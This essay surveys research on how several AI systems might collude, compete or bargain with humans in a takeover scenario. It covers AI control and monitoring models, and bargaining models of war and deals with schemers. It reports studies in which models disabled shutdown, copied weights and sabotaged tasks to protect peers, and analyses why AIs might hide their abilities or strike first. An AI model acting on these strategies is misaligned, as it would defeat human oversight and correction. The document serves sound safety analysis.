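Using AI systems to restrain one another can prevent any one of them from taking over alone, while making a joint takeover possible. Carlsmith argues that developers will probably build an agent, A, that people can restrain only with the help of other powerful agents, B, C and D. For example, stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and stopping an army run by AI may require another army that uses AI. If B, C and D are strong enough to stop A, all four together may well be strong enough to take over.

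A misaligned AI system, A, might not need the other AI systems, B, C and D, to join its takeover. If people can't stop A without help from B, C and D, A also wins if those systems do nothing, unless people notice in time and find replacements.

The argument can fail in two ways. First, people may not need other AI agents to restrain A. AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and ordinary technology whose workings humans can check, could do some of the security work. Second, weaker defenders may be enough in fields where defence is much easier than attack.

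Even if people need B, C and D, those agents may be unable to conspire, because they would probably need an unmonitored channel. Carlsmith thinks blocking such channels could be an important defence against systems somewhat above human ability, but that it could be difficult with much stronger systems whose work people don't understand. Developers can also fail to block channels between weaker systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its supposedly isolated agents shared a message board.

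In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects that even if all goes well, AI systems will come to write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehave. The systems could then take over if they all tried, so people would be safe only because the systems didn't try. This was not yet the case in 2023, when Christiano thought people would probably be OK if every system trained with deep learning turned on them at once.

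### Why rivals might share a system's aims

Amodei doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would work as well as one among people. People vary enormously, whereas AI companies use similar training and alignment methods, which may all fail in the same way. Training is also so expensive that nearly all systems may derive from a few base models. In a conversation with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo estimated that there would be about ten "minds", assuming that one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models.

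Most organisations will probably license a copy of an existing model instead of building their own. A company that builds its own has good reason to copy a training method that has already worked, because failed training runs are expensive. If a misaligned model helps build its successors, they may inherit its goals.

If AI systems are similar, a misaligned one is less likely to be the only one. Suppose that five leading systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only a 0.03% chance that all five are. If the five always turn out alike, both chances are 20%. Similar training would then make people less likely to face a misaligned system, but if they did face one, they would have no aligned systems to help them.

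*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. These findings concern errors rather than goals, but a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the system it watches can let a dangerous action through even if it shares none of that system's goals.

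*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by University of California researchers, reports that AI models sometimes violated their instructions in order to protect another model. All eight models tested did this, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with the other model, but never told it to protect that model. The models introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes and copied the other model's weights to an outside server, for example. The rate of such behaviour reached 99% in some conditions. It was higher when the other model had been cooperative, but models sometimes protected even those they recognised as uncooperative.

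These were test scenarios, and all eight models are now at least one generation old. The results also don't show that the models had a common goal. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be copying human patterns of protecting others or be generally averse to harming other agents. But the motive matters little to someone who relies on one AI to report or shut down another, because the dangerous system goes unreported or keeps running either way.

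### Why they might compete or report one another

Misaligned systems may be misaligned with one another as well as with people. Even two identical copies can conflict if each aims to keep itself running and only one computer is available. Humans are built very much alike and still fight wars. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular job, could also give different goals to systems that share a base model. On the optimistic view, partly aligned systems would side with people because they share a concern for human interests, while misaligned systems would have no shared goal to unite them.

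People could add to these divisions by rewarding AI systems for informing on each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes agents with an explicit reward for detecting and reporting collusion. Some would work alongside other agents and collect a bounty for reporting them. Some would only monitor messages and prices, and others would disturb the environment to test whether suspicious coordination persists. Their reports could trigger audits or sanctions, and could deter a conspiracy even if some were wrong.

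A plot is harder to keep secret when it needs many independent members. If each of ten systems has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 50 systems, it is about 0.5%. But 50 copies of one model might all report or all stay silent, in which case the chance of secrecy is 90%. A bounty scheme therefore needs informers from different developers who are willing to report each other, and the peer-preservation results give some reason to doubt that they would be. The proposal also draws on cases such as bid-rigging, where a failed detection costs money and the authorities can try again, which they might not be able to do after a takeover.

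The main objection is that systems much smarter than people might see through a scheme to make them inform on one another. If all of them would gain more from cooperating than from informing, they have good reason to find a way to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, for instance, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a new AI to enforce a treaty between them. The objection is strong when the systems are far smarter than people and can check each other's commitments. Systems close to human ability may be no better than human conspirators at telling an ally from an informer, and people will have to manage these systems first.

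Rivalry among AI systems can also harm people. Saklakov points out that one of two misaligned systems might confront humans early to gain an advantage over the other, and conjectures that this could draw other systems into the fight. He gives no proof, but the incentive is familiar from human arms races.

### Whether several powerful AIs are safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people should prefer a world with several superintelligences to a world with one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Even if most are not aligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

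The thought experiment depends on having many systems whose alignment is independent. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% with ten systems (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but only 27% with three. If all the systems turn out alike, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. A single aligned system may also be too weak to protect anyone. If 10% of the systems are aligned and the other 90% can agree on how to divide the world, the minority might only delay them. Small states survive partly because large states disagree about who should control them, and AI systems may not disagree about humans in the same way.

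Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise a different objection, that humans could become civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems. They tentatively prefer several systems, but accept that gambling once on a single system could be safer if such a conflict is likely enough. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) also leaves open how far humanity or its values would survive in a world of many powerful AIs, and expects this to depend on how well alignment works.

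Several systems may also not last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first power-seeking AI that tries to disable a second before the second can defend itself. One system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

In this model, the second system starts later than the first by the length of the lag and then needs time to prepare its defence. If the lag averages 15 days, and preparation averages 30 days for an attack and 3 for a defence, with modest variation in each, the first system is ready to attack before the second is ready to defend only about 0.3% of the time. If the lag averages 60 days and an attack takes only 6 to prepare, the first system is almost always ready first. With the six-month lag that Gan uses for China, an attack would have to take more than half a year to prepare before the second system had a chance of being ready in time.

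The condition does not depend on the length of takeoff because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it likely that the lag or the defence time will exceed the attack time, so under their model the world they consider safer is the less likely one. But the model assumes that the second system builds its defence from nothing after its own takeoff, whereas people and earlier AI systems could prepare some defences in advance. The model also covers only whether the second system saves itself, not whether it would defend anyone else.

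### EleutherAI's model of AI governability

AI systems may also gradually become more or less likely to side with humanity, as each generation helps build the next. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process in 2026. It divides the work AI systems do to build their successors into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that are easier to oversee and correct. Uncooperative work, which a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, tends to make them harder to oversee and correct. The model counts tasks, so one AI system can contribute to both pools.

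Work moves between the pools in three ways:

- **Leakage.** Humans and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative successors by accident.
- **Self-propagation.** Each pool produces more work of its own kind.
- **Detection and repair.** Developers find some of the misbehaviour and fix part of what they find, which turns some uncooperative work into cooperative work and discards the rest.

Monitoring improves as cooperative work goes into it, but uncooperative work goes into evasion, and growing automation makes systems harder to observe even if none of them tries to hide. Once human work is a negligible share of the total, the uncooperative share of new work is

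(1 − f) × (k(1 − u) + ru) / F

where u is the present uncooperative share, k is leakage, r is how well uncooperative work propagates itself compared with cooperative work, f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, and F is the total after discarding bad work. In the central case k is 0.062 and r is 1. When u reaches 25%, the model's equations give an f of about 0.19, compared with 0.28 today, and an F of about 0.96. The formula then returns 25% again, so the share stops rising. By that point about five sixths of the uncooperative work, before repair, comes from self-propagation.

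EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much as humans do to building AI. In the central case, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and 20% more than five years after parity. Drawing the uncertain inputs at random usually gives faster failures. Among the paths that end above 20%, the median passes 20% about 1.4 years after parity, the fastest quarter within about five months of parity, and the fastest tenth around parity. But 35% of all paths stay below 10%.

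Many of the inputs are guesses or rest on weak evidence:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour today | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tests |
| Share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers | 50% | Rough estimate from monitoring tests and cybersecurity figures |
| True misbehaviour today | 5% of tasks | The first figure divided by the second |
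| Leakage | 6.2% | Calculated on the assumption that today's share is stable, and set equal for humans and AI |
| Self-propagation, relative to cooperative work | 1 | Guess |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Guess |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | 4 months | Audit scores in five of Anthropic's reports on its models |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Between estimates from company revenue and technical progress |

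The guess about self-propagation matters most. Raising it by only 3 to 4% turns the central case into full takeover, while lowering it by about 30% keeps the share under 10%. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the effort on monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would also keep the share under 10%. Faster fixes alone can't get the share much below 8%, however, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

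The model also treats all misbehaviour as if it could pass itself on to later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could pass itself on, the uncooperative share would settle near 1.5%. But letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time lowers the fraction of safe paths from 35% to between 20% and 29%. The model assumes that nobody changes policy in response to what they see, and EleutherAI does not consider it reliable once the uncooperative pool is large. The model's dates also depend on the five-month doubling time, since a faster takeoff follows the same path in less time.

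Because the 25% figure rests so heavily on guesses, it is more useful for deciding which inputs to measure than for predicting what will happen. Uncooperative work could consist of thousands of unrelated shortcuts and cheats with no common plan, so the figure also doesn't mean that a quarter of AI systems would join a takeover. Such work would still make AI defenders less dependable, because some of the effort that should improve monitoring would go into avoiding it.

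Observed misbehaviour might give developers some warning. If it is no higher at parity than it is today, the chance of staying on a safe path rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But for every safe path in the sample, there is an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the safe path's indefinitely, so developers can't conclude from a clean record that the systems are safe.

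### The margin between coalitions

If other AI systems can join either side, the capability margin between the two coalitions decides a takeover. Suppose a misaligned system has a capability of 30, two rival systems have 25 each, and humans alone have 20. These numbers are invented and ignore how uneven real abilities are. The last column uses the ratio formula for contests, with an exponent of 2.

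| What one rival does | Takeover side | Opposing side | Margin | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists | 30 | 70 | −40 | 16% |
| Stays out | 30 | 45 | −15 | 31% |
| Joins the takeover | 55 | 45 | +10 | 60% |

A rival AI system that changes sides moves the margin by twice its own capability, because one side loses what the other gains. For example, if a misaligned system has a capability of 30 and the rest of civilization has 70, a rival that accounts for 25 of that 70 would move the margin from −40 to +10 by joining the misaligned system. To reach +10 alone, the misaligned system would have to grow from 30 to 80, which would take about 17 months if its capability doubled every year and everyone else's stayed the same. A rival could change sides in minutes, and tests of either system's skill would give the same results before and after.

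Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or coup, which has two stable outcomes. While people seem to be in control, each AI system does best to behave, because the others would help to crush it if it rebelled. Each does best to join a takeover once people seem to be losing control, because the others are joining too. A war could trigger the shift from the first outcome to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few early defectors could also trigger it, and the easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors would be needed.

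Small differences between AI systems can decide how many join a takeover attempt. Sociologists explain some riots with a model in which each person joins once enough others have. Suppose ten AI systems follow the same rule. The first would act alone, the second would join if one other had acted, the third if two had, and so on. All ten would then take part. If the second instead waits for two others, only the first acts. In both cases, a developer who tested each system in isolation would find that nine behave well.

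## How relative strength affects the choice between conflict and settlement

A misaligned AI system that could fight for control might instead settle for less, as the two sides in most human conflicts do. The capability margin affects whether humans and the system can reach a settlement and how much the weaker side gets from it.

### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists often explain war with a bargaining model that James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. In a war, side A wins the whole pot with probability p, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it:

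value of war to A = p(1 − d)

value of war to B = (1 − p)(1 − d)

The two values add up to 1 − d, which is less than the total of 1 that the sides could divide peacefully. Some division is therefore always better for both sides than fighting.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.4 to each, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both. A stronger AI gets better terms:

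| AI's chance of winning | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to humans | Human share in a deal both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1% to 21% |

In this model, even a very large margin is no reason to fight, because the terms of the deal already reflect it. But a much stronger AI would probably win with less destruction. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, it would reject any settlement that left humans more than about 2%. Goldstein thinks models of this kind stop applying when the AI is dramatically stronger, since people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

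### Strength that neither side can measure

A deal can fail if each side overrates its chances of winning. If fighting would destroy 20% of the resources at stake and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56% of the resources in a deal. These demands total 112%, so no deal is possible. The same is true whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

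Goldstein thinks humans and AI are unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a conflict. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and each side has a reason to bluff. Uncertainty alone need not cause disagreement, but AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from humans, and many people may assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Leaders who were certain of winning would reject any deal acceptable to an AI that put its own chance of winning above 25%.

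### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds exactly, because the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. In an example with two rounds, each with a pot of 1, a war in the first round destroys 20% of each pot and gives the winner what remains of both. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning now, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to humans. If they wait and the AI's chance rises to 90% in the second round, the hardest bargain it can drive leaves them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in that round. To match the value of fighting now, the AI would have to give them 1.04 in the first round, which is more than the whole pot.

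| AI's chance of winning now | AI's chance later | Share humans need now to keep the peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.56 | Deal possible |
| 30% | 70% | 0.88 | Deal possible |
| 30% | 90% | 1.04 | Humans do better to fight now |
| 90% | 90% | 0.08 | Deal possible |
| 90% | 99% | 0.15 | Deal possible |

Conflict may therefore be most likely when the margin is changing fast, rather than when it is largest. In the third row, both sides would gain if the AI could commit now to fair terms later, but it can't. In the last two rows, the AI is far stronger, and humans settle for very little.

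For humans, "fighting" an AI may just mean switching it off or refusing to build its successor. A weak misaligned system has a reason to wait because its prospects will be better later, but this also gives humans a reason to act now. An AI that expects humans to act may strike first.

The size of each shift in power also matters. According to Goldstein, rational rivals may be able to keep renegotiating while power shifts gradually, but sudden shifts have often led to war. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Automated AI research could shift power faster than in any of these past cases. Some possible compromises would also shift power, by weakening an AI that accepts an off-switch, for example, or strengthening one that wins the right to improve itself.

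Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on how fast they grow. The argument assumes that both sides act rationally and can make decisions as groups, and Goldstein does not estimate the probability of war.

A war might also be hard to limit. Human armies often spare civilians and cities because they want their own spared. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry in advance, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

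### Paying early misaligned systems

A weak misaligned system has a poor chance of winning and may expect a successor with different goals to replace it, so it could gain a lot from a modest payment. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes offering such payments. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, and an "early" schemer has no more than about a 1% chance of getting significant control of the future.

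In return for payment, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knows about. A foundation would hold most of the money until people could check that the AI had done what it promised. Systems strong enough to take over would probably ignore such an offer or demand a large share of future resources, so people lose the chance to make cheap deals as the margin grows.

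Redwood Research sees human credibility as the main obstacle to a deal. An AI can't sue a developer that doesn't pay, and an AI that doubts it will be paid needs a larger offer. Suppose an AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will pay. It needs an offer of 40. If its help is worth only 30, the deal fails, even though both sides would have gained from a deal they trusted.

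Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on Redwood's blog, considers credibility easier to fix than that. Developers could concentrate on deals that both sides can complete and verify within a short time. Pan gives more weight to other obstacles:

- The AI may be too weak to offer much that its developer couldn't get anyway.
- The AI may suspect that the offer is a test, or that people will later confiscate the payment.
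- A company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future.

Fast progress makes deals harder. Pan points out that there may be very little time between when ordinary controls still make deals unnecessary and when a developer can no longer offer enough. A developer that wanted to use deals would have to prepare its offer before the system it was meant for existed.

Training could make an AI willing to settle for a smaller share of resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that they prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100. An AI with a 10% chance of winning everything through conflict would want at least 10% of resources to stay peaceful if it valued them in proportion to their amount, but only 1% if it valued them by their square root. The proposal only helps if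 the training in risk aversion works in a system whose other training has failed.

### Legal rights as a reason to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using ordinary trade to make peace more valuable. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds that the AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

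They reject simpler remedies. Threatening an AI with punishment does little if it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off would help the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then make billions of small bargains that ordinary courts could enforce, such as trading computing power for a cancer drug. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

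On their numbers, attacking a peaceful partner stops being worthwhile only if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. If trade were worth 100 a year to each side, that would take more than 20 years of expected trade. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need some confidence that the other would not attack.

Humans might have something to sell even if AI became better at every task. An AI whose time is extremely valuable may gain more by paying people to do less valuable work than by doing it itself. But Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument, since these may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. For those systems the gain from trade is close to zero, so the dilemma returns.

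Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argues that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better to buy them than to risk being caught stealing.

One commenter objected that an AI with property rights might gain even more by also secretly starting a pandemic. The peaceful alternative could then be extortion, in which the AI repeatedly demands money not to release the disease. Barnett replied that extortion might happen but would probably not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth.

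### Peaceful deals that leave humans worse off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests that claim by comparing a peaceful deal with life before AI, whereas earlier work mostly compared peace with war. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If AI could make that outcome terrible for humans, they might rationally accept a deal that leaves them poorer than they were before AI.

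The model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_h | Share of resources that would leave humans as well off as before AI |
| b_H | Human well-being before AI |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without human help |
| γ | Harm humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its maximum output |
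| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its own goal it achieves with one unit of resources |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to human well-being instead of its own goal |

Humans had all the resources before AI, but they may now need only a share of them because AI makes resources more productive. If productivity rises fivefold, the share they need, x_h, is 0.2.

If talks fail, an AI that doesn't care about humans still gets θ − γ of its maximum output. If it makes a deal that gives humans a share x, it gets 1 − x. It therefore accepts a deal that leaves humans better off than before only if

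1 − θ + γ > x_h

The left side is human leverage, which combines the AI's dependence on people with the harm they could do to it.

| Independence θ | Harm γ | Most the AI would give | Enough if humans need 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 25% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 15% | No |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing | No |

The condition doesn't include capability, so a highly capable AI that still relied on people to run its power stations could have good reason to pay them well. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that AI grows more independent as it grows more capable and that the harm humans can do shrinks relative to its output. If that harm stays fixed at 15 units, γ is 0.15 when κ is 100 and 0.015 when κ is 1,000.

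The second assumption is more doubtful, because cutting the power to a data centre deprives an AI of everything it would have produced there, however capable it is. γ might therefore not fall much as long as humans can still cut the power.

Enough leverage doesn't guarantee humans a good deal either. If failed talks would leave humans with half their former well-being, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could push them down to about that level, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of inputs. An AI that didn't care about humans could have accepted a good enough deal in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

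Some people also have more leverage over an AI than others. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several competing groups, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one example, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about this group, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned by the time it is 50% independent, partly because in this example they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

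### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and conflict costs it nothing, only care for humans can make it leave them anything. Leaving them the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own goal and gives humans b_H. The AI is willing only if αb_H is at least (1 − α)κx_h, which means

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

With x_h = 0.2 and b_H = 0.632, the value that follows from Mohseni's formula for human well-being, the minimum rises steeply:

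| Capability κ | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

The exact figures depend on the units for human well-being and the AI's goal, so a developer could not test for a score of 0.97. Mohseni claims that the minimum approaches 1, which is perfect alignment, as capability grows.

The claim depends on the AI having insatiable goals, meaning that as it becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on it. If its goals can be satisfied and κ effectively stays at 1, the minimum stays at 0.24 however capable the AI becomes. In simulations where humans were in a very weak position, the median alignment required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

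The requirement also stays moderate if AI makes resources more productive for humans as fast as its own capability grows. Mohseni doubts that this can continue, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

Training AI to be risk-averse might also help here, but diminishing returns alone are not enough. If greater capability keeps raising the value of the last unit of resources, the minimum still approaches 1.

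### Halting, hiding and the spread of misaligned variants

Humans could also refuse to let AI become independent. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's deal and moving on to a stronger AI that will renegotiate it. As in Goldstein's argument, humans may refuse to move on even when both sides would have gained from doing so.

Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In one worked example, humans halted wastefully in 65% of the later situations if the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% if α, which measures how much the AI cares about humans, was 0.8. The rate rises because a partly aligned AI gives humans such good terms at first that they have more to lose. The waste disappeared only once α passed about 0.995.

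A policy of halting highly capable AI also gives AI systems a reason to hide their ability. Let V be what an AI gains if humans continue rather than halt, and η the probability that an evaluation detects the hiding. The AI hides its ability if it loses less than (1 − η)V by doing so. For example, if V is 10 and evaluations detect 60% of attempts, the AI hides if it loses less than 4 by hiding.

Under these conditions, as long as highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability, including the aligned ones. An AI caught hiding its ability is therefore not necessarily misaligned. The model assumes humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, so one way to avoid this result is to base the decision to halt an AI on more than its capability. The result also strengthens Goldstein's worry about measurement, because an AI's strength becomes hardest to measure when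 the decision depends on it.

A well-aligned population of AI systems might not stay aligned. Suppose each variant of an AI spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave humans a share x_a of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so without penalties the misaligned ones spread faster. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants still spread faster whenever σq is less than x_a.

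When the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, they catch less as misaligned variants become more common. That creates a tipping point at a misaligned share of

1 − x_a / (σq₀)

where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. If x_a is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.9, the tipping point is 56%. Below it the misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. If q₀ falls to 0.5, the tipping point drops to 20%, and at 0.4 there is no safe level at all. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

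Developers choose which AI systems to copy, and their choices may have little to do with how many resources a system keeps for itself. The theoretical model can account for this by counting a developer's decision to retire a misaligned system as a penalty, but developers have to recognise the misalignment first.

### An AI that no longer needs humans

Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from growing independence. As humans become less important to the economy, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to do so. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never interfere with the plans of people in modern cities, so few of those people have a reason to fight them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

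Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have. But an AI could leave humans worse off without being hostile, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. It would want to do this if its goals were insatiable. Most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though the animals threatened no one. Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately wage war on a powerless humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would compete with humans for the same resources.

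Mohseni also agrees that an AI with limited goals would give up little by satisfying people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to keep the power to correct the AI, and correction threatens even modest goals. The more effective correction is, the more the AI has to care about humans to allow it.
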